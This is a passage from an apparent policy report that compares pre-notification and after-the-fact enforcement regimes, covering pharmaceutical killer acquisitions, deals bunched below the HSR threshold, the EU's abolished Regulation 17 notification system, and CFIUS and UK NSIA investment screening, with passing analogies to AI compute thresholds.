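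Some pharmaceutical mergers cause a different kind of harm, in which the buyer shuts down the product it has bought. In the early 2000s Questcor had a monopoly on a hormone drug for rare conditions, including infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor and did not develop it. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for this pattern in more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They classed a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or drug project for the same type of treatment and with the same mechanism. Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue after purchase than projects bought by companies without an overlap, although the two groups had developed at the same rate before purchase. The drop was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, where a buyer had the most to protect.

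Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in the sample, or 46 to 63 a year, were meant to end a rival project. They tested several innocent explanations. The result also holds for acquired companies with only one project, so it does not depend on buyers dropping the weaker projects of companies that have several. Buyers do not seem to have wanted the staff either, since only 22% of the inventors moved to the acquiring company.

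Economists Incorporated's *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry* disputes Cunningham and colleagues' definition of overlapping drugs, and *Killing Innovation*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the evidence so far does not establish harm to consumers. Cunningham and colleagues also call the overall effect of such acquisitions on society ambiguous, because the prospect of selling to a large company encourages people to start drug projects.

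### Bunching below the line

Only the overlapping drug acquisitions cluster just below the filing threshold. Researchers detect this kind of clustering by sorting deals into narrow bands of value, using the bands further from the threshold to predict how many deals should fall just below it, and comparing that prediction with the actual count.

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), applied the method to American deals from 2001 to 2019. They found 28% to 45% more deals than expected just below the threshold. They also examined how companies keep the price down. Deals just below the threshold more often include an earn-out, a later payment that depends on how the business performs, which gives the buyer some discretion over the value it reports. Buyers in these deals are more likely to pay in cash and to keep the target's chief executive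 employed, and buyers of private companies pay a lower premium. The seller's managers seem to accept a lower official price in return for benefits that the filing rules do not count. The HSR Act forbids companies to structure a deal in order to avoid filing.

Deals can bunch at the $50 million threshold Congress set in 2001 without any attempt to avoid notification, because parties like round prices. In an appendix, Wollmann counts 293 deals at exactly $50 million and no more than ten in each of the nearest $100,000 bands, but also 200 deals at exactly $45 million and 142 at $55 million, where no threshold applied. A careless choice of price bands could therefore create a false bulge or hide a real one.

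Kepler and colleagues tested whether avoidance explains the bulge in mergers just below the filing threshold by looking for bulges where avoidance could not be the reason. They found none at deal values away from the threshold, none just under the following year's threshold, and none in industries that are always exempt, such as hotels. The bulge came mostly from mergers between companies in the same industry, and it was stronger when the companies were in the same area. This is good evidence that some companies arrange deals to avoid review, though competitors have the most reason to fear a review even when their merger is harmless.

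There is less evidence that these deals hurt customers. In the year after a horizontal merger just below the threshold, average profit margins in the industry rose by 1.1 percentage points more than after a merger just above it. Rivals' share prices also rose more when the merger was announced, which suggests that investors expected less competition. The direct evidence on prices comes from only three mergers, one of them just below the threshold.

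The number of deals in the bulge is also small. Kepler and colleagues calculate that if officials had reviewed them, second requests would have risen by 4% to 6%, or two or three a year at recent levels. Wollmann's 324 mergers a year are a much larger response, and they need not be near the filing threshold. A company can avoid filing by manipulating a price, but it can also lawfully buy a series of smaller competitors.

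Aggarwal and Baxamusa's study supports this reading. They looked only at listed targets, whose value is hard to manipulate because they have a market price, and found no bunching. But when they compared deals within $50 million on either side of the threshold, the exempt mergers led to less research spending, fewer patents and more concentrated markets. The results were similar for deals within $10 million. Rivals' profits also rose, though they should fall if a merger only makes the buyer more efficient. Exempt mergers did less harm if the buyer had already been through a review of a larger deal. One explanation is that a company behaves more carefully once the authorities know it, in which case a filing has value beyond the deal it describes.

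A lack of bunching is therefore poor evidence that a threshold works. Looking for bunching also requires hundreds or thousands of cases. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a few training runs just under a compute threshold would not be enough to show it.

### The price of a longer form

The studies suggest that officials miss harmful mergers mainly because nobody reports them. The agencies have also argued that the reports they receive contain too little information. Companies used much the same form for nearly 50 years, until the FTC finalised a longer one in October 2024. The new form required more detail about the deal, the companies' structure and the markets they compete in, so that officials could spot problems within the first 30 days instead of issuing a second request to find them.

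The FTC estimated in its rule that the new form would take an average of 68 additional hours per filing, ranging from about 10 hours for the simplest filings to 121 for a buyer whose business overlapped with the target's. At the agency's assumed hourly rate, 68 hours cost about $40,000. With the 3,851 filings of fiscal year 2025, the total would be about $150 million a year, nearly all of it falling on the 98% of deals that never receive a second request. The form would pay for itself if it led officials to stop, or companies to drop, one additional merger a year that would have cost consumers more than $150 million. A large merger could plausibly cost consumers that much, but nobody has shown that the form had such an effect.

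There is clearer evidence that companies tried to avoid the new form, which took effect on 10 February 2025. The agencies received 403 filings that month, up from 268 a year earlier, and 162 in March, down from 255. From February to April, filings were 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Most of the change was therefore in timing, as companies hurried to file on the old form. Turmoil in the financial markets that spring may explain some of the rest.

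A federal district court in Texas vacated the new form on 12 February 2026, a year after it took effect, and an appeals court refused to suspend that decision while the FTC appealed. Companies went back to the old form, although the agencies still accept the new one. The FTC maintains that the old form is inadequate for modern mergers. In March 2026 the two agencies asked the public how to improve the new form, and the FTC is considering another rule whatever the outcome of the appeal.

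## The European notification system abolished in 2004

Mergers reported under American law are hard to keep secret for long, because two companies become one. Most other agreements between companies are easier to hide. From 1962 to 2004 the European Community, later the European Union, relied on companies to file these agreements. In 1999 the officials who ran the system concluded that companies had almost never filed the most harmful ones.

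### What companies had to file

Article 85 of the Treaty of Rome, now Article 101 of the EU treaty, prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Such agreements are void, so no court will enforce them. Article 85(3) allows exceptions for agreements with sufficient economic benefits. For example, a manufacturer that appoints a single dealer for a region restricts competition but may persuade the dealer to invest in selling the product.

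The treaty's negotiators disagreed about who should apply the exception, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999). Some wanted an authority to approve each agreement, while others wanted any agreement that met the conditions to be lawful from the start. They settled on wording that allowed either system and left the choice to the Council, where the member states' ministers meet.

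The EEC Council chose a system of approval in *Regulation No 17* (1962), which gave the European Commission the sole power to grant exemptions, and only for agreements that the companies had notified. Companies did not have to notify, but an agreement that needed an exemption stayed void without one. A company that notified was also protected from fines of up to 10% of turnover for anything it did under the agreement before the Commission decided. The Commission could end that protection by telling the company that, after a preliminary examination, it saw no case for an exemption.

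The result combined licensing with notification. Until the Commission approved a filing, courts treated the arrangement as unapproved, as under a licence requirement. But a company that had filed could go ahead without risking fines until the Commission objected, as under a notification regime. There was no waiting period, and the Commission had no deadline for a decision.

The Commission had asked for this system in 1960 mainly because it lacked information. Its officials were unfamiliar with the markets, victims of cartels rarely complained, and Italy and Luxembourg had no competition law. Filings would give officials information, and having a single body grant all exemptions would keep the law uniform across six countries. The Economic and Social Committee, which advises the Community's institutions, warned in March 1961 that the paperwork could keep the Commission from examining what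 agreements actually did.

### The backlog

Companies with agreements that predated the regulation had until August 1962 to file them, and the EEC Council later gave agreements between two parties until February 1963. Companies that met the deadline were also safe from fines for their past conduct, and an exemption could reach back to before the filing. They therefore had good reason to file any agreement of doubtful legality. By 1967 the Commission had accumulated 37,450 cases.

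To grant an exemption formally, the Commission had to investigate, publish a notice for comment, consult a committee of national officials, and adopt and publish a decision. By 1999 it had to publish both the notice and the decision in 11 languages. It adopted 642 decisions of all kinds in about 40 years under Regulation 17 (Steppe, Devroe and colleagues, *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004*, 2024), or about 16 a year. At that rate, the cases on file in 1967 would have taken more than 2,000 years to decide.

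The Commission coped by deciding fewer cases individually. It published notices describing agreements it considered harmless, including those too small to matter. With the Council's permission, it also issued block exemptions, regulations that exempted whole categories of agreements, such as franchising contracts, if they met listed conditions. Eight were in force by 1999, and the Commission credited them with a considerable fall in filings.

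From the early 1970s the Commission closed most of the remaining cases with "comfort letters", in which a director told the companies that, on the information available, their agreement either did not need an exemption or qualified for one. By 1999 it was sending 150 to 200 a year, and it closed over 90% of notifications either this way or by shelving the file. Competitors and customers seldom had a chance to comment before a letter went out. The Court of Justice ruled in 1980 that the letters did not bind national courts, so a company that had filed to be sure of its position could still find that a judge disagreed with the letter.

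Some block exemptions also let companies notify an agreement containing a restriction that the regulation neither allowed nor banned. The agreement was then exempt unless the Commission objected within six months. The Commission considered extending this procedure to every agreement but decided against it, because it did not have the staff to check so many filings in time and an easier route would have encouraged companies to file more. It raised the same objection to simplifying its formal procedure. Speeding up reviews may therefore increase a regulator's workload.

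Notifications also took up time that officials could have spent looking for offences. Between 1988 and 1998, notifications made up 58% of new cases and complaints 29%, while the Commission started only 13% on its own initiative. The Commission admitted that the committee's warning had proved correct.

### What the filings missed

The Commission wrote in its 1999 White Paper that companies almost never notified the most serious restrictions of competition. Its best evidence, given in a footnote, was that in more than 35 years it had issued only nine decisions prohibiting a notified agreement that nobody had complained about. That is about one for every 4,000 cases on file in 1967 alone, and companies kept filing for decades after that. *Trawling for Minnows*, a 1998 book by the economists Neven, Papandropoulos and Seabright, covered the Commission's policy towards agreements.

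The figure of nine understates what filing achieved because it leaves out agreements that the Commission prohibited after both a notification and a complaint, and those that companies changed or dropped to win approval. A count of filings also cannot show how many cartels never filed. The Commission was arguing for reform, so it had reason to stress the system's failures. Even so, the incentives make its conclusion easy to believe. Companies that fixed prices or divided up customers had little hope of an exemption, and filing would have given the Commission the evidence against them. For agreements made after 1962, protection from fines began only on the day of filing, so a cartel that filed after three years would have admitted to three years of conduct that could still be fined.

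The Commission's record of catching cartels since then supports this reading. Steppe and colleagues found that 91 of its 112 cartel decisions between May 2004 and December 2022 began with a leniency application, in which a member reports the cartel in return for a lower fine or none. Leniency covers past conduct, which the protection for filers generally did not. A regulator can run a leniency programme alongside a filing rule, so the figure does not prove that notification had to be abolished. It does suggest that cartel members come forward when they fear that another member will do so first, or when reporting removes a penalty they already face.

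In the illustrative model of 1,000 projects, if companies filed only one harmful project in 20 instead of nine in ten, review would prevent 4,000 in harm instead of 72,000, and harmless filers would still lose 6,930. Their losses would exceed the harm prevented once more than about 91% of harmful projects went unfiled. In Europe, officials' lost time added to these losses.

Other companies filed notifications to obstruct a case against them. National authorities lost jurisdiction as soon as the Commission opened proceedings, and national courts could not grant exemptions. A company facing a lawsuit could therefore notify its agreement to the Commission and, in practice, halt the case. The Commission announced in 1997 that it would not give priority to such filings, but it could not stop companies from making them.

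### Leaving companies to judge for themselves

The White Paper proposed abolishing notification. It had also considered sharing the power to exempt with national authorities, but that would only have moved the filings to other offices. The Commission's later proposal for the new law, reproduced by EU Monitor, called authorisation by a single body "completely unsustainable" in a Union of 25 or more members.

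Regulation 1/2003 took effect on 1 May 2004. An agreement that meets the conditions for an exemption is now lawful from the day the companies sign it, without a prior decision. Companies and their lawyers judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, and they risk a fine and an unenforceable contract if they are wrong. National authorities and courts can apply the exemption too, so a filing with the Commission no longer stalls a national case. Block exemptions remain, and the Commission can make a company's promises to change its conduct legally binding.

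The White Paper would have kept one filing duty, for large joint ventures in which companies combine their production. These need heavy investment and are hard to undo, so the Commission wanted to review them in advance under its merger rules. Later work by Ottaviani and Wickelgren supports that reasoning.

The economic argument for the reform concerns how often officials make mistakes. *European competition policy modernization* (Loss, Malavolti and colleagues, 2008) finds that enforcement after the event is better than notification if the authority seldom errs, and worse if it often does. In an invented example, officials examine one agreement in five and impose a fine of 100 on any they judge harmful. A harmful agreement is worth 12 to its parties and a harmless one 4. If officials misjudge 5% of the agreements they examine, the expected fine is 19 for a harmful agreement and 1 for a harmless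 one, so companies give up the harmful agreements and keep the harmless ones. If officials misjudge 30%, the expected fines are 14 and 6, and companies give up both. Under notification, a company with a harmless agreement risks a refusal but no fine, so it still has a reason to go ahead and file.

This fits the Commission's own account. In 1962 the law was vague and officials were inexperienced, while by 1999 they had more than 35 years of decisions and court rulings to draw on. In an early version of the model, Berges-Sennou, Loss and colleagues (2002) justified the reform by a better understanding of markets. On this view, notification rules suit a new field and can be replaced by after-the-fact enforcement as officials learn. That favours notification for now in areas such as frontier AI, where the EU AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of their largest models. But the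 argument depends on later fines deterring harm, and Shavell's point about parties who cannot pay for the damage they cause limits how far it applies.

Loss and colleagues also found that an authority should exempt a class of agreements as a block if it expects them to be very beneficial on average, and blacklist the class if it expects them to be very harmful. Case-by-case review is then useful mainly for agreements in between. European law is close to this pattern, since block exemptions cover most ordinary contracts and the newer ones include lists of forbidden clauses.

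Some economists were concerned about the change. Depoorter and Parisi (2005), in *Modernization of European Antitrust Enforcement*, predicted that more agreements would benefit from the exemption once any court could apply it, and that litigants would shop around for the most favourable national court.

### The record since 2004

The Commission had predicted that its prohibition decisions would increase substantially once it no longer had to handle notifications. In a study for the Commission, Steppe and colleagues counted 121 such decisions between 1988 and 2003 and only 127 in the 16 years from 2007 to 2022, a period of the same length. The larger change may have been in the member states, where national authorities, including the British ones, adopted 931 prohibition decisions under the EU rules in the later period. Part of that must be new activity, because in 1999 seven of the 15 member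 states had not yet given their authorities the power to apply the EU rules.

The Commission now seems to choose more of its own cases. It started the investigations behind 44% of its main decisions between 2004 and 2022, compared with 13% of new cases in the last years of the old system. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers only main decisions while the second covers all new cases, and the first includes investigations that began with an informal tip.

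Enforcement after the event is slow. Half of the prohibition decisions that followed a formal complaint took more than seven years. A harmful agreement can do damage throughout that time, although cartels could also do so under the old system because they did not notify their agreements.

The Commission's own evaluation of the regulation, published in September 2024, concluded that abolishing notification had significantly reduced costs for companies and the Commission, and that the transition had been smooth, according to *Regulation 1/2003*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The cost reduction is credible, since nobody has to prepare or read the filings any more. The wider benefits are harder to attribute to the abolition. The Commission estimates that its cartel and other antitrust cases saved customers between €50 billion and €87 billion from 2012 to 2021, according to riskcompliance.biz's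 *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework*. Leniency would have produced some of those savings even if companies had still been filing agreements.

Companies with an unusual agreement lost the most from the change, because they can no longer insist on an answer before they act. The Commission can still declare an agreement lawful, but only in exceptional cases and in the public interest. None of the decisions from 2004 to 2022 that Steppe and colleagues counted was such a declaration.

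## Foreign investment screening in the United States and Britain

Europe's switch to enforcement after the event would work badly for foreign takeovers, because a hostile buyer can copy designs, read customers' data or cut off supplies to the armed forces soon after taking over. Many governments therefore screen foreign investment, but they disagree about who should have to file.

The United States lets companies decide whether to report most foreign investments, but it can review deals that nobody reported. Britain requires companies to report deals in 17 sensitive parts of the economy, including AI, and treats unreported deals in those areas as void. Neither country sets a minimum price for review, because a tiny company can own important technology. Buyers therefore can't escape review by pricing a deal just under a limit, as some companies do to avoid merger review.

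### The American committee

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) dates from 1975. The Treasury chairs it, and the other members include the departments of State, Defense, Justice and Commerce. It can act against a deal only on national security grounds.

The parties can file either a notice or a declaration. A notice is the full filing and starts a review of up to 45 days. Officials can follow the review with an investigation of up to 45 more days and, in extraordinary circumstances, one 15-day extension. A declaration is a shorter filing, and CFIUS has 30 days to respond. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review itself, or tell the parties that it cannot decide from the declaration alone.

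In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS counted 207 notices and 140 declarations, which are a shorter form of filing. It cleared 92 of the declarations, or 66%, asked for a full notice in 36 cases, and could not decide in another 11. Declarations succeed more often than they did at first. In 2019, when only some deals qualified for the short form, CFIUS cleared 35 of 94. But a buyer whose declaration fails has lost 30 days and must start again with a notice. Kirkland & Ellis (2026), a law firm, therefore advises clients that the short form is useful but carries some risk.

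If officials think a deal poses a danger, they first look for conditions that would remove it, a process known as mitigation. The parties might agree to keep certain factories in the United States, separate their computer networks, or appoint a government-approved security officer. CFIUS cleared 15 of the deals notified in 2025 subject to such conditions. It made 40 site visits that year and was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of it. At that rate, an average agreement gets a visit about every six years, so officials depend heavily on company reports and outside audits.

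If no conditions would be enough, CFIUS can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. The President can stop a deal or order the buyer to sell a company it already owns. Presidents made nine such decisions on the 2,263 notices filed from 2016 to 2025, four of them on notices from the last two of those years. A block can later be reversed. President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it that June after a new review and a security agreement.

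### Why companies file when they don't have to

Under American law, a buyer that files and wins clearance receives a safe harbor. Neither CFIUS nor the President will reopen the deal unless the parties misstated something important or seriously violated a mitigation agreement. A buyer that doesn't file lacks this protection and may have to sell the acquired company years later.

To see when this protection is worth having, consider a hypothetical deal worth $50 million to the buyer. Filing costs $2 million in fees and delay, and a forced sale later would lose the buyer $100 million. If officials discover half of all unfiled deals, the buyer does better to file whenever it thinks officials are more than 8% likely to object. Buyers then file only the riskier deals, as in Gonzalez and Benitez's model of voluntary merger filing. If officials discover a third or fewer, the buyer does better not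 to file, however dangerous the deal. A voluntary system therefore depends on officials' ability to find unreported deals.

Congress decided in 2018 that voluntary filing was not enough for some deals, and the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) led to compulsory filing for two groups of them. The first covers certain investments in companies that make or develop "critical technologies", which the rules define mainly by reference to export control lists. The second covers deals in which a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer, and the buyer acquires a substantial interest in a company involved in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. State-backed buyers may be willing to accept a commercial loss, so the threat of a forced sale may deter them less.

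Hanke (2021) told a congressional commission that many people consider FIRRMA the most sweeping overhaul in the committee's history. Leading business groups supported the final version, partly because Congress paired it with a new export control law. The compulsory part of the regime is still small. Only 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 were mandatory, although some companies required to file may have submitted a full notice instead.

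### Withdrawing a notice and filing it again

The parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, 58 of them after an investigation had begun. In 51 of the 61 cases, they then filed a new notice. Refiling restarts the 90-day process, so a deal that goes through it twice can take 180 days.

CFIUS says that in most of these cases officials had told the parties that the deal posed a security risk, and the parties wanted more time to consider the proposed conditions. If the 90 days end without agreement, CFIUS must either clear a deal it thinks is dangerous or send the President one that better terms might have made safe. Refiling avoids that choice. The 15-day extension that the law provides is too short and too rarely used to replace refiling. CFIUS used it for eight notices.

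| Year | Notices | Investigations | Withdrawn during investigation | Share of notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | 79 | 21 | 12% |
| 2017 | 237 | 172 | 70 | 30% |
| 2018 | 229 | 158 | 64 | 28% |
| 2019 | 231 | 113 | 30 | 13% |
| 2020 | 187 | 88 | 28 | 15% |
| 2021 | 272 | 130 | 72 | 26% |
| 2022 | 286 | 163 | 87 | 30% |
| 2023 | 233 | 128 | 57 | 24% |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 49 | 23% |
| 2025 | 207 | 114 | 58 | 28% |

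FIRRMA lengthened the first stage from 30 days to 45 in August 2018. The share of notices withdrawn during investigation then fell by half, but by 2022 it was back to 30%. Part of the rebound may be due to the declaration, which has been open to any deal since 2020 and has probably drawn easy cases away from the notice process, leaving those that take longer on average. Even so, the figures are little evidence that a somewhat longer deadline ends the problem.

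The deadline also seems to determine how long ordinary cases take. Half of the reviews that ended at the first stage in 2025 took at least 45 days, the full time allowed. The median for cases that went to an investigation was 91 days. A deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next working day.

The countdown to the legal deadline also stops when Congress fails to fund the agencies. Three such lapses, in the autumn of 2025 and early 2026, stopped it for more than 120 days in total. Clifford Chance (2026), another law firm, thinks the autumn shutdown probably contributed to the rise in withdrawals and extensions in 2025. The shutdown cannot explain the longer pattern, since the share withdrawn exceeded 20% in seven of the ten years.

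Refiling makes the committee's statistics harder to interpret. Because the parties refiled 37 notices within 2025, the 207 notices represent at most 170 separate deals. Chinese investors filed the most notices, 33, but Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada lead when each deal is counted once. Chinese investors therefore probably refile more often than others, which would make sense if their deals raise harder questions.

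### Finding the deals that nobody filed

CFIUS looks for unreported deals in commercial databases, press articles, intelligence reports, public tips and referrals from other agencies. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases and looked more closely at 90. It opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings in nine. In two more cases the parties filed after officials contacted them. In 2024 it opened 76 inquiries and requested 12 filings, according to Steptoe. Clifford Chance considers the government shutdown a likely reason for the fall in inquiries.

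In 2022 MineOne, a company with mostly Chinese owners, bought land for cryptocurrency mining within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming without filing with CFIUS. CFIUS learned of the purchase from a public tip, and in May 2024, almost two years after the purchase, President Biden ordered MineOne to sell the land.

Nine requests out of thousands of candidates could mean that companies file nearly everything that matters, or that officials have time to pursue only a few leads. CFIUS calls these cases among its most complex, which fits the second explanation, and Treasury is still hiring staff for the work. Enforcement of the filing requirement is also light. In 2025 CFIUS formally found two failures to make a required filing and was still investigating others that companies had admitted.

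### Britain's compulsory filings

The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, reverses the American priorities. Any buyer, British or foreign, needs government approval before it takes a large stake in a company that carries out listed activities in any of 17 areas, such as defence, energy, data infrastructure, AI and synthetic biology. For these deals the Act works as a licence requirement.

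A purchase completed without approval is void, so the buyer does not legally own the company and would struggle to resell it or borrow against it. Completing one is also an offence. White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher. A buyer that failed to notify can apply for retrospective validation, which, if granted, makes the purchase legally effective.

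Deals outside the listed areas work much as in the American system. Companies may file voluntarily, which removes the uncertainty about a later review. Otherwise, ministers can call in the deal for up to five years after it closes if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security.

The Investment Security Unit, which runs the system, has 30 working days after accepting a filing to clear the deal or call it in for closer study. Officials then have another 30 working days to review a called-in deal, which they can extend by 45 and, with the buyer's consent, for longer. The government then clears the deal or issues a final order, which can impose conditions, block the purchase or reverse it.

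Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) summarises the latest official figures, which cover the year to March 2026. The unit received 1,324 notifications, 46% more than two years earlier. Of these, 1,135 were mandatory, 147 voluntary and 42 retrospective. Officials reviewed 1,220 notified deals and called in 54 of them, or 4.4%, along with six that nobody had notified. They issued nine final orders, compared with 17 the year before.

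Eight of the nine orders allowed the deal with conditions. One, described in A&O Shearman's *Business as usual?*, barred a maker of fire safety devices from developing networked devices and from marketing them with partners in countries outside an approved list. According to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026), the ninth order blocked a joint venture that risked passing technology for graphene, a material with military uses, to a Chinese company.

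The British government identified 42 possible offences of completing a deal without approval, down from 60 the year before. It accepted assurances that the buyers would not repeat the mistake, and it has never imposed a penalty for failing to file. Voiding unapproved deals seems to serve much of the purpose that fines serve elsewhere, since it gives a buyer a strong private reason to come forward after a lapse. Late applications fell from 5.5% of all compulsory filings in 2024-25 to 3.6% in 2025-26. These percentages leave out buyers who never came forward, and the threat of losing the shares may not deter a buyer who intends only to copy the technology.

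### Where the final orders come from

Britain publishes its results by type of filing, which allows a comparison of compulsory and voluntary filings within one system. The figures below combine 2024-25 data from the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2025) with Norton Rose Fulbright's breakdown of the nine orders for 2025-26.

| How the deal reached officials | Number in two years | Final orders | Orders per 100 |
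|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory notification | 2,089 | 14 | 0.7 |
| Voluntary notification | 281 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Retrospective application | 97 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Not notified, called in by ministers | 13 | 4 | 31 |

Voluntary filings were about three times as likely as mandatory ones to lead to a final order. The gap was wider at the call-in stage, where officials in 2024-25 called in 17% of the voluntary filings they reviewed (20 of 120) but only 3% of the mandatory ones (28 of 912). Companies tend to file voluntarily when they suspect that ministers would otherwise call the deal in, so a voluntary filing is a sign of risk, while a mandatory one shows only that the target works in a listed area.

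But more than half of the orders came from compulsory filings. Some of those buyers would have filed voluntarily, though nobody knows how many.

In 2025-26, five of the nine orders concerned deals that had not been notified on time: three were never notified and two were filed late. Three of the six unnotified deals called in that year ended in orders, while about 1,100 mandatory filings also produced three. The rate for called-in deals is high partly because ministers can call in only deals that already look suspicious, but it still shows that a few well-chosen cases can be valuable. An unnotified deal isn't necessarily a breach of the law. Its target may have been outside the 17 areas, in which case the deal shows the limits of the list rather than dishonesty by the buyer.

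### Slower reviews within the legal deadline

British officials met their first deadline, 30 working days, in every case in 2025-26, as they had the year before. Deals still took longer because that period starts only when the unit accepts a filing as complete. The average time to accept a mandatory filing rose from seven working days to 11, nearly three times as long as in 2022, according to Paul, Weiss. For voluntary filings it rose from eight to 13. A&O Shearman noticed that the government removed its five-working-day target for accepting filings from its guidance the day after it published the annual report.

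Once the statutory review period starts, officials use nearly all of it. They took a median of 29 of the 30 working days allowed to call in a mandatory filing, and Paul, Weiss estimates that a harmless deal now takes about two months to clear. After a deal is called in, the clock stops whenever officials formally request information. The median deal that ended in a final order officially took 99 working days but actually took 122.

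American and British reviews can both run longer than their deadlines suggest. In the United States the parties withdraw and refile, which restarts the clock, while in Britain the delay builds up before the clock starts and while it is paused, so the official record shows no missed deadlines. A company waiting to complete a purchase would learn more from the total time between filing and decision than from the share of deadlines met.

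### How many problem deals each filing finds

In this comparison, a problem deal is one that officials cleared only on conditions, that the parties dropped after officials raised security concerns, or that the government blocked. The American column includes both notices and declarations.

| | United States, 2025 | Britain, year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 347 | 1,324 |
| Deals investigated in depth | 114 | 60 |
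| Cleared on conditions | 15 | 8 |
| Dropped after security concerns | 7 | 4 at most |
| Blocked | 2 | 1 |
| Filings for each problem deal | About 14 | 100 to 150 |

The British figure is a range because four buyers withdrew after a call-in, and officials might have cleared some of those deals. The American figure would be lower if each deal were counted only once. Either way, the United States reviews far fewer filings for each problem deal it finds, as one would expect when buyers who foresee no objection can choose not to file.

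The American system's high yield per filing doesn't prove that it misses fewer dangerous deals. Officials' judgement is the only evidence that any of these deals was dangerous. American law forbids CFIUS to reveal even that a particular company has filed, and the UK Government (2022) notes on its official list of orders that it doesn't have to publish anything about a deal before a final order. Outsiders can look at prices to check whether the authorities were wrong to clear a merger, but there is no published list of leaked designs for checking investment screening.

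Britain receives many harmless filings mostly because the legal duty to notify is so broad, rather than because companies file as a precaution. The government expected a similar pattern. In 2020 it forecast 1,000 to 1,830 notifications and 70 to 95 call-ins a year, according to Norton Rose Fulbright, although it assumed a lower threshold for compulsory filing than Parliament adopted. *It’s that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) puts the British total at almost four times Germany's.

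Some companies file as a precaution, but this is hard to measure because a cautious company in a listed area simply sends a mandatory form. Companies also make the opposite mistake, and 12 of the 37 filings that officials rejected in 2024-25 should have been mandatory notifications. If companies can't tell which form to use, some must also be unsure whether to file at all.

The AI rules show why a list of activities needs regular revision. A&O Shearman reports concern that the current definition of AI covers too many deals. The government plans to limit it to businesses that create or modify AI systems, and in most cases to exclude those that only use them. It also wants to exempt some reorganisations within a corporate group, which rarely change control. Mitchell and colleagues note that the government expects its changes to the list to have little effect on the number of filings. They argue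 that exempting internal reorganisations would free officials to study deals that might be dangerous.

### Investment that never happens

The figures for both countries cover only proposed deals. A foreign investor who decides not to propose a deal because the review would be too slow or uncertain leaves no record with the screening authorities, so researchers have to infer the number of lost deals from changes in the market.

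*Mild Deglobalization* (Eichenauer and Wang, 2024) was the first study of the effects of screening across many countries, using data on cross-border mergers and acquisitions from 2007 to 2022. Governments began screening different sectors at different times, so the study could compare screened sectors with unscreened ones in the same period. Cross-border deals in the screened sectors fell by roughly 12% on the lowest estimate.

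Whether a fall of that size is good or bad depends on which deals disappeared. *Selective Scrutiny*, a study of technology acquisitions from 2013 to 2023, found that Chinese companies sharply reduced their American purchases after FIRRMA, while buyers from allied countries changed little. Congress wanted this result, but relations between the two countries worsened in the same years and Beijing had tightened its controls on money leaving China, so the law can't explain the whole decline.

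*National Security Policies and Corporate Investment*, which studied what happened after CFIUS refused particular deals, found wider damage. Foreign takeovers of similar companies became rarer and those companies' share values fell. The paper concludes that investment in the industry probably fell as well. The effects of refusals are easier to isolate than those of the laws themselves, because a 2007 reform of CFIUS coincided with the financial crisis and FIRRMA took effect during the Covid-19 pandemic. However, refusals are rare, so the study had few events to work with.

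Startups are particularly exposed to investment screening because they depend on outside capital. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* reviews the American evidence and finds that knowledge passes from startups to their foreign investors, so the security worry has a basis. Restrictions also reduce the capital available to startups and break up networks in which foreign and domestic funds invest together, which harms some American funds that no screening rule covers. The same tension arises over American investment in Chinese AI companies, where the worry is that money and expertise will leave the United States.

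In the illustrative model of 1,000 projects, which set harm at 100 times the benefit of a harmless project, deterrence was worthwhile as long as a review rule discouraged no more than 30 harmless projects for each harmful one. That ratio gives a rough test for investment screening. Suppose a sector would have had 1,000 foreign deals and screening deterred 12%, or 120. If about 7% of those 120 were harmful, matching the share of problem deals among American filings, then screening deterred about eight harmful deals and 13 harmless deals for each one, which would be worthwhile. If the share was about 1%, as in British filings, it deterred around 100 harmless deals for each harmful one, too many to be worthwhile.

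Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for the deals that never happened. In the United States, buyers choose whether to file, so 7% is probably too high for foreign deals in general. Buyers with something to hide have the most reason to stay away, so either figure could be too low for the deals that screening deters. The harm from losing a military technology could also be far more than 100 times the gain from an ordinary investment. In a review of the research, von Zedlitz concludes that the mere possibility of screening can drive out sound deals and that the security benefits remain unknown.

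Uncertainty can deter even investors who would pass easily. In 2021 the sale of Playbrush, a Viennese maker of electronic toothbrushes for children, to the Japanese company Sunstar went through investment screening. Exempting trusted investors or reviewing them faster would reduce this deterrent, and in 2025 the US Treasury began a pilot scheme that collects information from frequent investors before they have a deal to file.

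Britain has refused to create a fast track based on nationality. One difficulty with the idea is that buyers with British links accounted for 72% of accepted notifications and five of the nine final orders in 2025-26. Norton Rose Fulbright explains that the government counts the locations of both the purchasing company and its ultimate owner, and that the purchaser is often a British company. A fast track for British purchasers would therefore have to check who ultimately owns them, or a foreign owner could qualify by setting up a British subsidiary.

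## US limits on investment in Chinese AI

Since 2 January 2025, a US Treasury rule, 31 CFR Part 850, has banned some American investments in Chinese technology companies and required investors to report others. For AI companies, whether a deal is banned or must be reported depends partly on training compute.

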